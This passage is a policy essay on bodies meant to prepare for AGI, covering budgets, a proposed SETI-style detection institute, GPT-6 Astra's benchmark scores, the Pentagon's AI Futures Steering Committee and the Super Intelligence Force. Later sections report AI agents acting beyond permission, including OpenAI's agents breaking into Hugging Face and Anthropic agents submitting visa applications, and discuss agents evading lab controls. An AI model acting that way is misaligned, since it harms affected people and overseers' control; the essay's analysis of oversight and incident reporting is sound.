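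Another reader answered that "Concrete plans translate into a budget" but a general wish to find a solution does not. Lee then suggested uses including better computer security at AI companies, research grants, and a reserve to compensate people and businesses if a government had to shut AI down suddenly. The exchange supports spending more than $100 million but does not establish the right amount. The comparison with SETI can show that a budget of zero would be odd, but it gives no basis for choosing between $2 million and $200 million.

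### An illustrative budget

A better method is to add up the cost of the work the body would do. The figures below are illustrative assumptions. A policy, legal or administrative employee costs $175,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and a technical specialist costs $300,000. The body tests models that companies or governments already run, so it does not need to train its own.

| Yearly cost | Small | Medium | Large |
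|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, legal and administrative staff | 5 people, $0.9 million | 28 people, $4.9 million | 140 people, $24.5 million |
| Technical specialists | 1 person, $0.3 million | 12 people, $3.6 million | 160 people, $48 million |
| Computing | $0.1 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Travel, meetings and outside contracts | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Total | About $1.5 million | $10 million | $100 million |

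The small body could organise meetings, keep a list of experts, write contingency plans and publish an annual review of the evidence. It would cost a little more than MIRI did in 2015. With only one technical specialist, it would have to rely on other people's tests of AI systems.

The medium body could run its own tests throughout the year, hold emergency exercises and investigate incidents. Its budget would be $10 million a year, the same as Breakthrough Listen's yearly funding and the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget. Donors would have to give $250 million, a quarter more than Antonio left to SETI, to fund it permanently from an endowment that pays out 4% a year. Annual government funding would not require such a gift, but it can be cut, as it was for NASA's survey a year after the survey started.

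The large body could inspect several companies at once and keep staff on call around the clock. It would spend as much in one year as Milner promised over ten, and unless it had legal powers to inspect companies, most of its extra staff would have little to do. Competition for specialists would also raise its costs the most. If specialists cost $600,000 each instead of $300,000, the small body would need about $1.8 million a year, the medium one $13.6 million and the large one $148 million.

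Founders could start with the small body and expand it once officials or companies were using its work. This would limit the loss if nobody used it. But hiring and training twelve specialists might take a couple of years, and some forecasts put machine intelligence not much further away than that. Founders who take those forecasts seriously have a reason to recruit the technical staff first, before settling the rest of the organisation.

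## The proposal for an AGI institute modelled on SETI

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Daniel Castro describes the Center for Data Innovation's proposed SAGI Institute, whose researchers would mainly work on recognising AGI when somebody builds it. They would try to agree on the signs and levels of AGI, design tests, and write rules for anyone who detected it. AI companies and universities could voluntarily submit their results, and whistleblowers could report researchers who hid theirs. If AGI arrived, the institute would alert the world.

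Castro's article probably appeared in late 2023 or in 2024. He discusses a climate-style panel on AI safety, which Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in autumn 2023. On 6 December 2023 his colleague Hodan Omaar said in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that nobody had yet invoked SETI as a model for AI, so he may have written after that.

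Omaar's version of the institute would also prepare a response plan and decide whom to notify. Its staff would concentrate on detection, unlike those of a safety research institute, which needs a lot of computing power and many engineers. Castro likewise wanted safety research and ordinary product regulation to continue separately.

### Why not a panel or an inspection agency?

Castro rejects two better-known models. He doubts that a panel like the one on climate change, which summarises a mature science, could give clear and timely advice on AGI, where research is young and experts disagree about the basics. Omaar adds that such a panel might produce a "brittle consensus" from thin evidence, or become politicised. Castro thinks an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy would wrongly treat AI as equivalent to nuclear weapons and lead to heavy restrictions. He considers both ideas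 premature because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

His point about disagreement also counts against his institute, whose first job would be to get the same experts to agree on what AGI is. He can reply that researchers don't need a shared theory of AGI to run a test and publish the score, and that having several levels of AGI allows for several definitions. His last reason is political. He presents the institute as a compromise between people who think AGI is imminent and people who think it may never come. He also hopes that American and Chinese scientists could work together on detection, as American and Soviet scientists did on SETI during the Cold War.

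Sceptics concede less in the compromise, because the institute could not restrict anyone. This fits the Center's general opposition to slowing AI down. In March 2023 it responded to calls for a pause with a statement titled *The Sky Is Not Falling: Accelerate, Don't Pause, AI Advancements*. That June, Omaar raised the alien-invasion objection in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* to argue against making AI extinction risk a global priority. Castro kept the comparison but concluded, more mildly, that governments should respond to AGI as they had to the possibility of aliens, by funding a search.

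The Center supports some regulation of AI. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro, 2024) sorts 28 worries about AI by the response each deserves. It recommends AI-specific regulation for four, including government surveillance and harmful automated decisions. It puts superintelligence in a different group of eight, for which it recommends measures such as research funding and support for industry standards.

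### Does the comparison with aliens hold?

Astronomers have to search the sky because they do not know where a signal might come from. AGI would come from the organisation that built it, most likely one of a few well-known companies, so a government could ask those companies what they have or pass a law requiring them to answer.

But knowing who builds a system does not reveal what it can do, and even its developers may be unsure. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, puzzled the company when it took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems play unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Companies also choose what to publish. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says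 the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's measure of economically valuable work, although the company defines AGI in terms of such work.

So an institute would have something to look for, but it would have to look inside companies. Unlike astronomers, who can search the sky without permission, Castro's researchers would depend on volunteers and whistleblowers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that US government review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. A law requiring disclosure would be the kind of regulation that Omaar and Castro did not recommend for superintelligence.

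Timing is a more serious problem. An alien civilisation would still be light years away when astronomers detected it, but an AGI would already be running in a data centre, perhaps in thousands of copies, and its developers might have used it for months. An institute that waited for proof of AGI before planning a response could be too late.

Castro and Omaar have a partial answer, because their institute would write its plans beforehand and could issue a warning at a lower level of AGI. This works only if systems pass through the levels slowly enough. In the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%. If the institute had set its warning at 20% and its alarm at 60%, OpenAI's models would have passed both thresholds from one model to the next.

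AGI may also have no moment of arrival to detect. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes Brockman of OpenAI as dating the AGI era to "this model, the last one, or the next one". A system can be better than people at some work and worse at the rest, whereas a signal from space is either artificial or not, even if astronomers take years to find out.

An institute could deal with this by drawing a line anyway. Most countries treat people as adults from a particular birthday, although people mature gradually, because courts and employers need a rule they can apply. The line would be useful if it prompted action at roughly the right time. But if the institute reported regularly on gradual progress towards that line, its work would be more like the milestone monitoring that the White House recommended in 2016 than like SETI.

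### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how hard it would be to choose that line. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure this, its staff had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many moves they needed. People can solve every game. An AI system must work out the rules and the goal for itself, and loses marks for wasted moves.

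ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this setup, and in a run at another setting it used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so the setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

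Both setups are reasonable. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use the features involved. It also found that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different setups. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

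OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the test. Business Standard notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI, but Fried reports that Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached it. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier.

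ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus went further, judging that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his definition of AGI. Everyone in this dispute had access to the same published scores, so an institute that only collected results would not have settled it.

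### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on

OpenAI and Microsoft had already tried to leave such a decision to experts. From 2019, their partnership included a clause that would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026) traces the clause through several versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Accountants could check that figure, but it measures sales as much as intelligence.

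On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration by the company. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

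The clause no longer seems to be in force. In February 2026 the companies said that their definition and process were unchanged, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement does not mention the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Siegler records Brockman telling reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which supports this reading.

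The panel had weaknesses that Castro's institute would need to avoid. It could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not investigate a company that stayed silent. OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist the declaration. The two companies could drop the arrangement whenever they preferred certainty about payments, and they apparently did so within six months. An institute with its own budget and charter would be harder to remove.

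### A trigger for the institute

Suppose the institute adopts this rule:

*Issue an alert when one AI system scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, in either of ARC Prize's setups, and averages at least 50% on three tests of computer and office work.*

The three tests could be OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks) and AutomationBench (multi-step workflows). OpenAI published the scores below at Astra's launch. Claude Opus 5 is a model from Anthropic.

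| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Not given | Not given | 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Average of the three work tests | 45.8% | 50.9% | 57.8% |

Astra meets both conditions, so the institute would have issued an alert on 3 September. Brockman might call the alert correct, but by ARC Prize's judgement it would be a false alarm. Astra scored well under half on AutomationBench, and the rule includes no test of whether Astra does the work better than people.

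The same rule could miss the arrival of AGI. A system might do most office jobs better than professionals, average 95% on the work tests and solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but make so many unnecessary moves that it scores only 80% on the games. That system would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, but the institute would not announce it. The institute would also not announce a system that a company used internally and never submitted for testing.

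Changing the rule to prevent one error makes the other more likely. If only the standard setup counted, Astra would not set off the alert, but neither would a more capable system that needed its memory features to do well. Lowering the 90% to 75% would set off the alert for the imaginary system, but also for more systems that are merely good at games. If any setup counted, a model already on sale could meet the rule because an outside company had written better software around it. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a setup in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level.

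Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system really is AGI, given its scores, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed arrival. An alert is worth issuing if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an arrival is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the institute should issue an alert whenever the probability that AGI has arrived exceeds 1%. If the alert shuts down an industry and the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 50%. Researchers would have to estimate this probability by judgement, because they have no earlier arrivals of AGI to compare with the scores.

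The institute could therefore use two stages, much as SETI researchers check a signal before they announce it. A system that met the rule would undergo a month of further tests, which is cheap enough to justify many false alarms, and the institute would report to governments only if the system also met a second, stricter standard. Astra would have entered the first stage but might well have failed the second. The institute's staff would need to run these tests themselves, because *Fortune* found, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI had altered five of its published figures after the launch. The institute could afford the computing, since Astra's best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000 and the $1 million computing budget of the medium-sized body described earlier would pay for 38 such runs a year. However, it could test only models that companies agreed to submit.

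## The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Castro's institute remains a proposal, but the US Congress has ordered the creation of a body to prepare for AGI. The annual defence law of December 2025 required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials by 1 April 2026, with a report to Congress due on 31 January 2027. In early December 2026 there still seemed to be no public record that the committee existed.

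### From a Senate bill to the law

The Pentagon had senior committees on AI before anyone in Congress proposed one for AGI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* reports that a council at the level of four-star generals replaced a three-star steering group. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel that closed in 2021, also wanted the department's top leaders to be more involved, and Inside Defense reports that its members were advocating a new senior-level steering committee. The commission's co-chairs, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, testified to a House subcommittee.

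On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, proposed a committee specifically for AGI. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as AI systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee.

Congress enacted the idea through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual bill that it treats as essential and often uses to pass other measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape the provision, traces the final text to section 1626 of the Senate's version and section 235 of the House's. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* covered the compromise when negotiators published it. The provision became law on 18 December as section 1535, which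 AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces.

| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI, with a definition | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI, with no definition |
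| Officials named by post | 13 | The same 13 |
| Adoption | A strategy for adopting AGI | A policy and a strategy for adopting, governing and overseeing advanced AI |
| Resources | What adoption requires, including loans and purchase commitments | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
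| End date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The law covers a wider subject than Rounds's bill and gives more attention to risk. Rounds wanted the strategy to include "ethical and policy guardrails", but his bill did not mention human control of AI. The law adds technical guardrails and requires the committee to assess whether people could override an AI system, but the guardrails have to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical".

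*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus 2026) points out that the law leaves AGI undefined, although an earlier version of the act used Rounds's definition. The committee can therefore study a system without deciding whether the system is AGI, which avoids an argument like the one over GPT-6 Astra. But its first duty covers AI "more advanced than any existing" system, and the meaning of "existing" is also unclear. Astra did not exist when Congress passed the law. The committee's policy has to cover Astra if "existing" refers to December 2025, but could leave it out if the word refers to the date of the report.

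Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that senior leaders should track AGI before it exists, so that the US understands its rivals' progress and can respond responsibly. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had made a more general case two months before the bill. In an interview, RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he said he did not know how AI would develop, but that AGI's consequences would be great enough to make planning prudent. I. J. Good made much the same argument in 1970. The argument supports having a plan, but does not show that a committee of Pentagon officials is the best body to write it.

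### Members and duties

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, co-chair the committee. The other named members are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from defence "innovation centers", so someone from a university or company might join. The law does not name the under secretary for policy, although Pentagon rules normally require that official's approval for autonomous weapons.

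Section 1535 gives the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, and for reducing its risks.
2. Forecast how AI could develop towards AGI, taking account of new models, AI agents, chip designs and infrastructure.
3. Assess where adversaries' use of AI is heading, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect military doctrine, training, resources and future commanders.
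5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, measurable goals and an estimate of the resources required.
6. Analyse how adversaries could use advanced AI, and develop defences.

Suppose the committee forecasts that within two years an AI system will plan an air campaign in minutes, faster than any officer can check the plan. The committee would then have to find out whether China is close to a similar system and how to defend against one. It would also have to decide when an American commander may use such a plan unchecked and how the commander could overrule it, and estimate what the training would cost.

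The law gives the committee no new power to command anyone, and the only thing it must produce is a report. In practice it is more than an advisory body, because its members have influence through the posts they already hold.

### Deadlines and the sunset clause

Congress set the deadline for creating the committee 104 days after enactment. This is far shorter than the three-year lead time in the earlier example because the members already work for the department and don't need to be recruited.

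Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) estimate in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. If each meeting lasted two hours, the members would spend six to eight hours together on six large subjects, and other people would have to do most of the work. The Deputy Secretary must publish the report, apart from any classified annex, so outsiders will be able to judge at least part of it.

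A sunset clause ends the committee on 31 December 2027. Demis Hassabis, Metaculus's users and the expert panel all expect AGI after that date. If any of them is right, the committee will close before AGI arrives and could help only through the policies it leaves behind.

The same law created a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and a task force on secure environments for experimenting with AI. The team lasts until the end of 2030 and the task force until January 2030. The committee ends before either of them, although its subject is the furthest in the future. The early end date may encourage officials to finish the work, and it gives Congress a date by which to consider renewing the committee. But the law has no provision for reconvening the members if AI reaches a particular level of capability in 2028.

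The committee will have eleven months left after its report. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than the report, because the members could update their policies and put them into effect across the department. The law sets no further deadline for results, so Basumallik and colleagues want members of Congress to keep asking about the committee's progress.

### What is known about the committee so far

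As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had created the committee on time or whether the committee had met. None seems to have appeared by 4 December either, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced any members beyond those the law names by post. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to tell Congress or the public that the committee exists. By contrast, the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of setting up the team that assesses AI models. The report due in January is the first thing the committee must make public.

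On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff-level briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent", but that was four weeks before the deadline for setting it up and does not show that anyone had done so. Neither Banks nor the department seems to have said publicly whether the briefing took place.

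In the letter, printed in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks suggests six topics, all connected with China. Intelligence analysts could start studying some of them immediately, such as which companies and scientists matter most to Chinese AI, and whether power use, cooling or chip deliveries would reveal a secret data centre. Banks also asks whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly and give one country a lasting lead.

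The defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year could extend the committee or change its duties. The published summaries do not mention the committee, but they leave out most of the bill, so the full text may still refer to it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and that the Senate voted on 14 July against starting debate on its own. The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon. The Senate bill would allow a separate command for autonomous systems and set up a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

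Congress is still interested in AGI. A March list by With Honor (2026), a group that works with military veterans in Congress, includes two relevant proposals for the Senate bill. One would add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China. The other would make threats from AGI a responsibility of the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who would keep that duty after the committee closed. An amendment list from the House Armed Services Committee includes a proposal by Representative Ronny Jackson to require a report on the Pentagon's plan for an AI institute under another section of the 2025 law. A similar request about the steering committee would at least establish whether it exists.

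### Authority, time and independence

Pentagon programmes compete fiercely for money and their leaders' attention. Basumallik and colleagues think a committee at this level could get AGI onto the agenda. The department has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. If the members agreed that every AI system used in command needed a manual override, the acquisition chief could require it in contracts, the services could train people to use it and the finance chief could budget for it. An outside panel could only recommend these steps.

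But people in such posts have very little time, and section 1535 gives them no dedicated staff or budget. The body with six staff in the earlier illustrative budget would cost about $1.5 million a year, roughly a millionth of the $1.15 trillion in the House's 2027 defence bill. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will delegate the work to less powerful subordinates, who might satisfy Congress with a report but postpone the difficult disagreements.

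The number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to official figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described using AI to draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. He was not talking about the committee's report, and using AI need not make a report worse. But Michael sits on the committee, and the time he saves on drafting will improve its work only if he and his colleagues use some of it to settle policy. He must also make time for the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which he helps lead, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

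The committee also lacks independence. Its named members all work under Hegseth, whose AI strategy of January 2026 stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus notes that the strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down. Committee members could still conclude that a system was too dangerous to use, but they would be contradicting their superior in a report to Congress. Congress could easily have reduced this problem by reserving a few seats for outside scientists or asking independent experts to review the report.

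### Staff shortages in a different Pentagon office

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division provides some evidence about the department's capacity for this kind of work. The division, which is not part of the steering committee, promotes the responsible use of AI that the department is already building or using. It belongs to the office of the chief AI officer, who sits on the committee.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the division on 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) gives the main finding, that by February 2026 the division had filled only three of the 10 posts authorised in 2023. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was restructuring after moving to Michael's part of the department.

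The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. A working council run by the division did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the staff had other priorities. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet. While the council was not meeting, four parts of the department had difficulties that closer collaboration might have eased.

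KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, and that three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small compared with the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

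Congress set a minimum number of meetings in section 1535, which avoids one of the council's weaknesses. The staffing shortage is harder to avoid, because a committee without its own staff would probably have to borrow people from offices like this one. The comparison is limited, though, because restructuring explains some of the vacancies and a request from the Deputy Secretary would probably get a faster response than one from a small division. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter.

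In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and programmes stayed the same. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September directing agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, so it does not mean that the office has begun preparing for superintelligence in the usual sense. The change could make the committee's report harder to follow, because the committee has to distinguish current AI from much more capable future systems and may have to call both "Super Intelligence".

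### The military remit

All six duties concern the armed forces or their adversaries. The committee does not have to consider what would happen if AGI put millions of accountants and programmers out of work, or if a company used it to gain political power. Americans worried about these effects would need another body to study them.

The narrow remit could also distort the military advice. In his RAND interview, Mitre warned against a strategy designed around a single problem. A "Manhattan Project" for AGI might keep the US ahead, but it could also push China into a race and make the world less stable. A moratorium might prevent people from losing control of an AI system, but it could let China take the lead. Officials whose main job is to prepare for conflict may notice the dangers of falling behind before they notice the dangers of racing.

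Defenders of the committee can reply that the people who will carry out a plan should make it. If an enemy used advanced AI to attack military networks, the officers on duty would have to rely on the equipment, training and authority the Pentagon had already given them. Pentagon officials know these arrangements, including the secret ones, and can change them. They know much less about unemployment insurance, which the Labor Department could plan for.

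This is a good reason to have a military committee, and it also reduces the risk that nobody acts on the report. But the committee works for the whole country only if other departments make plans too and someone checks that the plans fit together. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the attack came from one private company and hit another. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon's committee to develop defences against an adversary who used AI in this way, but it does not clearly require the committee to plan for a similar accident at an American company.

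## The US Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate the US government's work on AI. Its remit is much wider than that of the Pentagon's steering committee, and it has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. The group held its first official meeting eleven days after the announcement, whereas Congress gave the Pentagon 104 days to set up its committee. Trump acted after a summer in which AI agents had entered computer systems without permission several times, most notably when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

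### The order and accord of 29 September

Five days before the announcement, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, on websites and in documents whose wording is not set by statute. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The Force takes its name from the order, so it deals with all kinds of AI, and most of its work so far concerns systems that companies already run.

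On the same day, six companies signed a White House accord on safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now also develops AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

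### Leaders and charter

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. He once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and has cited how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the other participants, who include three vice chairs as well as Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The two participants from outside the government are David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

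The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The White House gave few details at first, but *The Wall Street Journal* and Politico reported on a copy of the charter. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarises their accounts. The Force is to examine threats to biosecurity, the water supply, banking, energy, transport, farming and the emergency services, and to recommend changes in the law. Its report must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, as well as the consequences of too much regulation.

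At the first meeting, on 15 October, the leaders adopted the charter and divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* gives the arrangements:

| Part of the work | Leader | Leader's main position |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the accord | Jay Clayton, with Sean Cairncross | Director of National Intelligence; National Cyber Director |
| Incident reporting and response | Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering |
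| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law |
| Study of AI risk | David Sacks | Outside participant |

The risk study appears to be the one that the Force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other "dual-use" applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could include a machine that people cannot control. Information about jobs and the economy will go to the Department of Labor, so the Force leaves much of that subject to that department.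 The Pentagon committee does not have to consider it either.

### When the report is due

Trump announced the Force on 4 October, but its 120 days began when it adopted its charter, according to Semafor and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It adopted the charter on 15 October, so day 120 is 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement would give 1 February.

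The Pentagon committee's report is due on 31 January, twelve days before the later date. If the committee produces any findings, Michael, who sits on both bodies, could use them in the Force's report.

The Force may not last beyond February. CNA quotes a White House statement that the first meeting "formally established the group for 120 days", so in effect it expires after that unless Trump renews it. All the forecasts of AGI discussed earlier, apart from claims that it has already arrived, put it later than February.

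### Money, staff and legal powers

The White House does not seem to have published a budget or staff count for the Force. Its leaders presumably borrow staff from their own departments, which would explain how they could start within two weeks, but the leaders all have other full-time responsibilities. Kupor's agency has no special expertise in critical infrastructure, which is mainly the responsibility of Homeland Security and the departments that oversee each industry, but it could help the government recruit AI specialists faster.

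The Force also has no known power to make rules, or to inspect or fine companies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can already sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices and order them to file reports on how they do business. It might therefore be able to demand some information about AI incidents without a new law, though a company could challenge the order.

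Formally, then, the Force is an advisory body. Its influence comes from its members' posts and their access to the president, as with the Pentagon committee.

### Incident reporting

The Force's first case involved Anthropic. MeriTalk (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that between May and August the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for US visas through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again.

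The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael's group is to work out how companies should warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts or tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. According to the press accounts of the charter, the Force may also consider automated alerts.

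So far no law requires companies to send these warnings to the Force. Stan notes that Bloomberg, citing the White House, reported that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But two days after that meeting, Clayton said in an interview that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and cited the visa case as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

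Some arithmetic shows why a voluntary system may fail for the incidents that matter most. Let *R* be what a company loses by reporting an incident, through investigations, delays and bad publicity. Let *q* be the probability that outsiders would discover it anyway, and *P* the extra penalty for having hidden it. A company that considers only its own costs will report if

*q* × (*R* + *P*) > *R*

If *R* is $20 million, *P* has to exceed $20 million when *q* is 50% and $180 million when *q* is 10%. A company may notice when a laboratory's agent breaks into its systems, but there may be no outside witness when an agent gets round the controls inside its own laboratory. Such an incident could still give the earliest warning that people are losing control of a system.

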